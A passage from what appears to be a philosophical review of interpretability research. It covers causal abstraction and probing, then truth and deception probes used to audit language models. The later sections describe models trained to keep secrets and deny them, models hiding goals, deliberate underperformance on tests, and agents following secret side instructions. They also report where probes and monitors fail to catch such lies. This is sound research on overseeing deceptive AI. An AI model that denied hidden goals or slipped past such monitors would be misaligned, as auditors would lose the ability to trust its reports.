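If those activations do encode whether the two squares match, the network should now answer "yes", as it would if neither pair matched, even though the two squares are still in its input. The score is the percentage of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

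*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that learned this task. No group of its units corresponded to either verdict, because the information was spread across units that also carried other information. The verdicts could be found only after rotating the activations, which means re-describing them along new axes, each a weighted mixture of the old ones. A computer finds the rotation by adjusting it until the swaps produce the right answers.

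Geiger and colleagues define a system as running an algorithm if the two match in this way under some mapping from a suitable class. Rotations are one such class, and the definition does not specify which others to allow.

### A mapping that does the work itself

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be any one-to-one function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

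- The possible inputs form a list, even an endless one, as texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer if we ignore rounding. They concede the third can fail in theory but think language models satisfy it in practice.

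Under the second assumption, each layer preserves all the information in the input. A flexible enough mapping can therefore compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from a layer's activations, even if the network never computes that variable. After a swap, the mapping has to turn the altered values back into activations, and the third assumption guarantees that some activations produce the required answer.

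The proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. Their flexible mappings were neural networks that could run both forwards and backwards. On Premack's task, they tested a network with three layers of 16 units. With rotations, the score fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the separate verdicts are hard to find there. With a flexible mapping, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. It passed 80% even in an untrained network with random connections.

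They also used Pythia, a family of language models that is available at many stages of training. Each prompt named two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ended with Kristi giving something to someone the model had to name. The right answer was "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Of the sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), only models with 160 million or more learned the task. Yet flexible mappings matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. The mappings also matched it, less accurately, to the small trained models that had never learned the task.

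The proof assumes a network that can do the task, so it doesn't cover these last results. Here the ability must have come largely from the mapping, which was trained on the algorithm's answers. Similarly, an interpreter who turned a stranger's babbling into correct answers to sums would be doing the sums himself. Sutter and colleagues noticed a trace of this even when the mappings were rotations, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

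Attempts failed for an algorithm that stores the first object before comparing anything. It scored about 50% with every mapping, apparently because the mappings were too small.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Other things besides a flexible mapping can cause trouble. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

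The network was small enough for an almost exhaustive search. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of it that computed the function perfectly on their own. They then interpreted the units in each part as logic gates and found 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per part. In a separate search, they applied the swapping test to two candidate algorithms. Both passed with a perfect score, in a total of 159 places.

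An example with invented numbers shows how one unit can support two interpretations.

| Inputs | Activity of the unit | Reading if "1" means above 0.3 | Reading if "1" means above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The unit computes "or" with the lower threshold and "and" with the higher one. Block's gate could also be read either way, but here there may be a right answer. If later units respond differently to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the unit is counting how many inputs are 1, which neither reading captures. Piccinini's requirement that the rest of the mechanism treat every instance of a digit alike would then rule out both readings.

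Some of the other explanations may not compete. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network could contain two copies of it. A part that can do the computation by itself also need not be the part that does it in the intact network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly points out that, under the general definition of causal abstraction, two models can agree under every matching intervention without that agreement showing where in the network a variable is.

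As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond four functions did not clearly reduce it further. Language models learn many tasks at once, so they may be less ambiguous than these toy networks, but nobody can count their interpretations the same way.

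### Readable features from random numbers

John Hewitt and Percy Liang raised an earlier form of this worry about probes in 2019. A probe that sorts words into nouns and verbs might be detecting the difference in the activations, or it might have memorised the label for each word. To tell these apart, they devised *control tasks*, in which they gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does well on random labels, it can memorise, so its success with nouns and verbs is weak evidence about the network. Aryaman Arora and colleagues later applied the same check to causal abstraction.

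An untrained network can serve as a similar control for *sparse autoencoders*, which researchers use to split activations into parts people can interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero at any given word. Researchers hope that each number corresponds to one concept. They give a language model passages where a number is active, have it describe what the passages have in common, and measure how well the description predicts where else the number will be active.

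Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and for copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In the largest model, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained original. The gap was wider in smaller models. When the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, the descriptions were barely more accurate than chance.

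The descriptions of the random copies can still be true. A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a feature that is active only at "Tuesday" does track that word. But it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. The usual scores miss one difference between trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random copies they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few.

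### How much of Searle's wall comes back?

These results resemble Searle's claim that his wall was running WordStar. Chalmers replied that a system runs a program only if it would also match the program in cases that never happened, not just in those that did. The table goes through the steps behind the wall example.

| Step in the argument about the wall | Does it apply to a network? |
|---|---|
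| The wall is never in the same condition twice, so every moment can have its own label. | Yes. Every input has its own activations. |
| The observer can group the conditions in any way. | Yes, if the mapping is unrestricted. |
| The observer looks up what the machine does, then labels the wall to fit. | Partly. Researchers fit the mapping to the algorithm's answers, but it can then work on inputs it has not seen. |
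| The match covers only what actually happened. | No. It has to hold when researchers swap activations between inputs. |

The last row matters most because it means that Chalmers's first reply to Searle's wall does not work here. An unrestricted mapping has a label for every case that a swap between inputs can produce. Chalmers had foreseen a similar problem. He imagined a system with a dial and a record of its inputs that also had the right dependable connections, so he required separate parts of the system for separate parts of the program.

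That requirement would block most unrestricted mappings, because the parts they pick out can each depend on every unit in a layer. But the rotated axes in the network that learned Premack's task also depend on many units. If separate parts have to be separate groups of units, that network does not run the algorithm either, even though it does the task and passes the swapping test. But if any redescription can supply the parts, the untrained networks run the algorithm too.

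Searle's conclusion is also stronger than these results support. He held that no physical fact makes a thing a computer. Sutter and colleagues conclude only that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information, and such an assumption could be true or false. But their work does not solve what Searle called the really deep problem. When Geiger and colleagues say that a variable means "these two faces have the same expression", they assume that the inputs already stand for faces, and no result about the algorithm explains why the inputs do.

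### Which restrictions are facts about the network?

The most common restriction is to allow only *linear* mappings, such as rotations, which only mix activations in fixed proportions. One reason is that a unit usually begins by adding up the activations it receives, each multiplied by a fixed weight, so a linear mapping finds roughly what the next unit could read in one step. Linear mappings also gave more sensible results for the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, which began to do the task about 3,000 steps into training. The most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start, whereas the linear one improved roughly as the model did.

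But some networks may not encode information linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that stored a sequence of symbols by using the size of the activations to mark each symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable encoded non-linearly in a large language model trained in the usual way, but Sutter and colleagues cite studies as strong evidence of non-linear encoding. Linearity is therefore a hypothesis whose truth depends on the network, even when a researcher assumes it without checking.

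Linear mappings can also seem to find rules that a model doesn't follow. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a Pythia model for an absurd rule of grammar, that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine ones take "are". The model's activations have one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that pushes the next verb towards the plural. A new axis running diagonally between the two picks up both. Replacing the value on this axis in a sentence about a man with the value for "woman" then changes the verb, as if the model followed the rule. The mapping was only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

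The same team found a more plausible case in Llama 3.1 8B. A person carries a one when adding 27 and 64, but not when adding 18 and 11. The researchers used activations from 18 + 11 to change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as if they had removed the carried one. Yet when they deleted the two directions that the mapping had used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently doesn't need this "carry" to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

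Success on new inputs is a better restriction than this example may suggest. Nobody could use the labelled wall to predict its fifth minute, whereas a mapping that handles unfamiliar cases captures some regularity that does not depend on the cases used to build it. When Sutter and Minder's team trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low, which showed that much of its earlier success had depended on particular names. The researcher chooses how different the new inputs should be, but the network and the mapping determine the result. The false rules in *Parasite Features* worked on sentences and sums that the mapping had not seen, so testing on new inputs of the same kind is not enough. Deleting the supposed variable, as the researchers did for addition, separately tests whether the network relies on it.

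Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows whether a result depends on what the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish seemed to respond to photographs, because the researchers had made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Chance can also make AI models look similar. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report that many apparent similarities between large models disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for it. Researchers still have to choose which untrained network to use, and the choice affects the result. Heap and colleagues got results closer to those of the trained models when they drew random parameters with the same average and spread as the trained ones than when they used Pythia's actual starting parameters. Once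 that choice is made, however, the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores does not depend on the researcher's preferences.

Some replies question whether there has to be a single correct explanation. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that interventions can work through pathways that are normally dormant in the network. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues answered that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the network's behavior. Williams and colleagues compare networks with living things, which biologists describe as cells, organs or whole animals without asking which description is the real one. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand the network, predict its behavior and intervene on it.

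This is a good answer to someone who thinks an explanation in terms of units must compete with one in terms of variables. It helps less with Méloux and colleagues' network, because they kept the purpose and level of description the same and still found thousands of competing explanations. Control is also a low standard, since the absurd rule about "man" and "woman" lets a researcher control the verb but would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model chooses verbs when nobody intervenes.

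Simplicity is the hardest to defend as a fact about the network. Sutter and Minder's team found no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated mapping, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one additional unit is a reason to dismiss an explanation. What counts as simple also depends on the vocabulary used, as Fodor showed with his example of fridgeons.

Geiger and colleagues point out that we may need to appeal to simplicity to make sense of error. Suppose a network follows the algorithm for Premack's task except that it treats one mismatched pair as matching. To say that it misrepresents that pair, we need a reason to prefer this algorithm to a slightly longer one that includes the exception. The longer one fits the network perfectly, so according to it the network makes no error. Preferring the shorter one might be justified if it better predicts what the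 network will do elsewhere, or if further training tends to remove the exception, and researchers can check both.

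## Truth and deception probes: does an internal state show what a model believes?

A safety auditor may want to know whether a language model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal. The denial doesn't help, since an honest model with no hidden goal would give the same answer. Some researchers look inside the model for a state that separates true statements from false ones, or honest replies from deceptive ones. They usually use a probe, so the doubts about what probes detect apply here too. Even if a probe does find a state that guides what the model writes, that state may not show what the *model* believes.

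### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave two language models true and false statements and trained a small neural network to classify each statement as true or false from the models' activations. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained the network on five topics and tested it on a sixth. The network was highly accurate, and they called their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying".

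Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that the test included statements like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (guessing would score about 50%), even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe that detected truth should label one penguin sentence true and the other false, so these probes must have relied on something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

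Later probes did better. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics. But negation is the easiest such problem to fix. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that researchers have to train probes on settled facts, which have things in common besides being true. For example, most are easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them.

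Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a related problem with wrong answers that a model gives because it has learned a strong association between two things. The activations behind these answers largely overlap with those behind correct ones, and Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge. This overlap makes such errors harder to detect. It is less clearly a problem for detecting beliefs, because a probe for belief should respond alike to a true belief and a sincere mistake.

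### Probes for deceptive replies

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe to detect deception instead of falsehood. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in their instructions. In an example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. Both continue with the same words, "The blue whale is the...". Because these words are the same, the probe can learn only from how the instruction changes the activations. That change might reflect an intention to deceive, but it might also reflect the instruction to play a liar.

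The researchers then tested the probe on full replies. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) lists four of their test sets, which cover roleplay, insider trading (two sets) and deliberately poor performance on a test. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag about 1% of ordinary replies, and reported that it caught 96% of the deceptive replies in the roleplay set.

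In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual words, pooled across replies, although the probe classifies a reply by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also tested detectors on models without prompting them to lie. They trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One type acts on the belief that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it says it has no information.

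They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the proportion of lies caught and the proportion of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 50%. The Apollo probe's median fell from 85% on prompted lies to 52% on these models. A new probe, which uses the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", fell from 81% to 65%. The causes seem to differ. The Apollo probe also failed when a prompt gave an ordinary model the secret about gender, so it misses this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The new probe scored 85% on the prompted version, which suggests that the training caused its decline.

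A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 82% on the trained models. That comparison is not quite fair, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the cases in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

In October 2026 a team at FAR.AI reported much better results. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations and let the largest ones combine activations from six layers and many words. They tested the probes on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, although one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, their best probe caught 94% of the lies and raised false alarms on 3% of the honest denials. The words can't explain this result, because the two conversations look alike without the reasoning. But the probe may still be responding to a topic that training has made special for one model, rather than to whether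 the model takes its denial to be false.

Researchers still dispute how far such probes generalise. *Rift* (2026) claims that lies have a largely shared signature across model families and languages, and that a probe trained on roleplayed lies also detects lies in a bluffing game. But researchers had told the models to lie in both cases, so the result doesn't conflict with the failure on trained secrets.

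A probe can also have a high overall score but miss many deceptive cases when few false alarms are allowed. The usual summary figure, AUROC, is the probability that a random deceptive case scores higher than a random honest one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of deceptive runs when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%.

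In *AgentDecept*, Google's Gemini produced the deceptive runs, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe was therefore not reading a state of the model that had deceived, and GLM could detect deception in a transcript without being deceptive itself.

### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

The internal state that a successful truth probe finds may merely correlate with truth, as it did for the early probes. The model may also use the state to keep track of what is true. Or the state may be, or constitute, one of the model's beliefs.

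Showing that an internal state reveals what a model believes requires the kind of evidence used in Harding's tests. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for such evidence by asking a model whether a statement was true and editing the supposed truth state to see whether the answer changed. Landau and Keren would also want to know how the state contributes to the model's successes and failures.

For the third, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The better a state meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

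| Condition | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | Good for simple facts |
| Coherence | A sentence and its negation get opposite readings, and rewording makes no difference | Poor for early probes, better for later ones |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works for every subject | Mixed: Marks and Tegmark found different directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities |
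| Use | The model relies on the state as it would on a belief | Some for true-or-false questions, little beyond them |

An auditor depends most on uniformity, which means that the internal state works the same way across different kinds of questions. Researchers can check a probe's accuracy on questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, but they want to use it on questions whose answers they don't know, such as whether the model has a hidden goal. Without uniformity, the probe's readings on those questions would be of no use.

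Use is the hardest condition to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain. If pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence that the state works as a belief. But the effect of a belief also depends on the model's goals. True beliefs help both someone who wants to inform us and someone who wants to mislead us, yet the two will say opposite things. So researchers who change a belief inside a model often don't know what output to expect, whereas they know which verb to expect when they change a noun from plural to singular.

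### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most research on the insides of models finds concepts, but we need to find *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding the complete proposition isn't enough, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has war as its goal.

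Some probes recover whole propositions. Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues in which one probe finds names in a text, another finds countries, and a third identifies which name the model has tied to which country, giving results such as "Greg lives in Italy". A truth probe has an easier task, because the researcher supplies the sentence and the probe only classifies the model's response to it.

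An alarm from a deception probe indicates that something about a reply resembles deception, but not which claim the model takes to be false, what it believes instead, or what its goal is. Chalmers doubts that probing extends easily to goals, because researchers would already need to know some models' goals to train a probe for them.

He also distinguishes beliefs that are active at a given moment from those a system merely has, as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France. In a neural network, active beliefs would be in the activations and the others in the *weights*, the connection strengths fixed by training. A probe reads only activations, so a negative result during a conversation about cooking is no evidence about a goal that the conversation does not activate.

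### From a component to the whole model

McDowell held that a frog sees the fly, while the signals in its optic nerve make the seeing possible and have content only in an "as if" sense. He was not writing about computers, but his distinction raises a similar question about probes. A probe reads a state in one part of a model, and an auditor wants to know whether that state shows what the model as a whole believes.

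On a strict reading, McDowell's distinction between a whole creature and its parts rules out inferring what a model believes from an internal state. Believing is something a whole creature does, so a state in layer 22 cannot be a belief. A more accurate probe would not change this, just as recording from more nerve fibres would not show that the nerve sees.

This is a good objection to calling the state a belief, but the state can still be evidence of one. An X-ray of a broken leg is good evidence that someone can't walk, even though it is the person who walks and not the bone. On this more permissive reading of McDowell, which seems the better one, a probe's result can support a claim about the model once independent evidence connects the state with what the model as a whole says and does.

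Researchers already use behaviour to judge what a model believes. To establish that their models held the secret beliefs, Cooney and colleagues checked the written reasoning and then gave the models new tasks that the belief would affect, such as the French translation. The versions built on their newer base model acted on the belief about gender in 78% of these cases. When the Apollo probe then scored close to chance, the researchers concluded that the probe had failed, not that the models lacked the belief. Even the labels in ordinary tests depend on behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right.

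Behaviour can mislead as well. A model trained to deny something may have learned to do so by reflex, without believing the thing it denies, and Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of real belief in most of the earlier trained models they surveyed. Direct questions don't settle the matter, because Llama 3.3 70B, which many of those models are based on, confessed to hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about them. Williams and colleagues argue that studies of behaviour and of mechanisms should inform each other, and this seems a clear case where they should.

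It is also harder to say what the whole is for a language model than for a frog. The same network can play an honest assistant in one conversation and a swindler in the next, and a model deep in a role may treat the role's false claims as true. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore define belief relative to a context. By their definition, a model believes something in a conversation if any of three things holds:

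1. The conversation contains clear evidence for it.
2. The model says it once researchers remove whatever was pressing it to say the opposite.
3. The model could not have done well in training without taking it to be true.

These rules are workable for labelling data, but the first attributes beliefs too readily. A person can read clear evidence without taking it in, and presumably a model can too.

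Someone could also reject the question by arguing that a language model is not a subject. McDowell's frog has a life in which it gets things right or wrong, and a network that continues text arguably has none. If so, its states may still carry information, but it doesn't believe anything. Murray Shanahan gave a different reason in 2022: a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet they track the truth. This reply works against Shanahan's argument, but it doesn't show that tracking the truth is enough to make something a subject.

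Chalmers suggests a way to avoid the dispute. Researchers can speak of *generalised* attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat has such attitudes when it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70. An auditor could then ask what a model represents as true and what it aims at, and leave open whether it believes or wants anything. However, "lie detector" would then be a loose description. Williams and colleagues note that lying, as philosophers usually understand it, requires beliefs and the ability to make assertions, and that deceiving requires an intention.

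### What an auditor can conclude

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* is that they help catch bad behaviour alongside other methods, even if they respond to something that accompanies lying rather than to the lying itself. The *strong hope* is that they support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability".

There is good evidence for the weak hope. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that had a task from a user and, in some runs, secret instructions to also do something else. After each step they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, slightly better than the best monitor that read only the agents' actions, and they take far less compute to run.

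An alarm is still only a reason to investigate further. Suppose one reply in a thousand is a lie, and a probe catches 73.2% of lies but also flags 1% of honest replies. In 100,000 replies, it would catch about 73 of the 100 lies and flag about 999 honest replies, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

A probe's failure to flag a denial is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a model's denial is equally likely to be honest or a lie. If a probe with those rates does not flag the denial, the probability of a lie falls from 50% to about 21%. With the 94% detection rate and 3% false-positive rate that Hollinsworth and colleagues report for hidden goals, it falls to about 6%, just short of what the strong hope requires. Both calculations assume that the probe works as well on the audited model as in the tests, and the Apollo probe's results show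 that this assumption can be badly wrong.

More testing alone may not remove this uncertainty. To measure how many lies a detector misses, researchers need lies that they have identified in some other way, so their tests leave out any lie that no existing method can reveal. Those are the lies an auditor would most like to catch. A model could also pursue a harmful goal without representing itself as having it. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag the model's denial, because the denial would be sincere.
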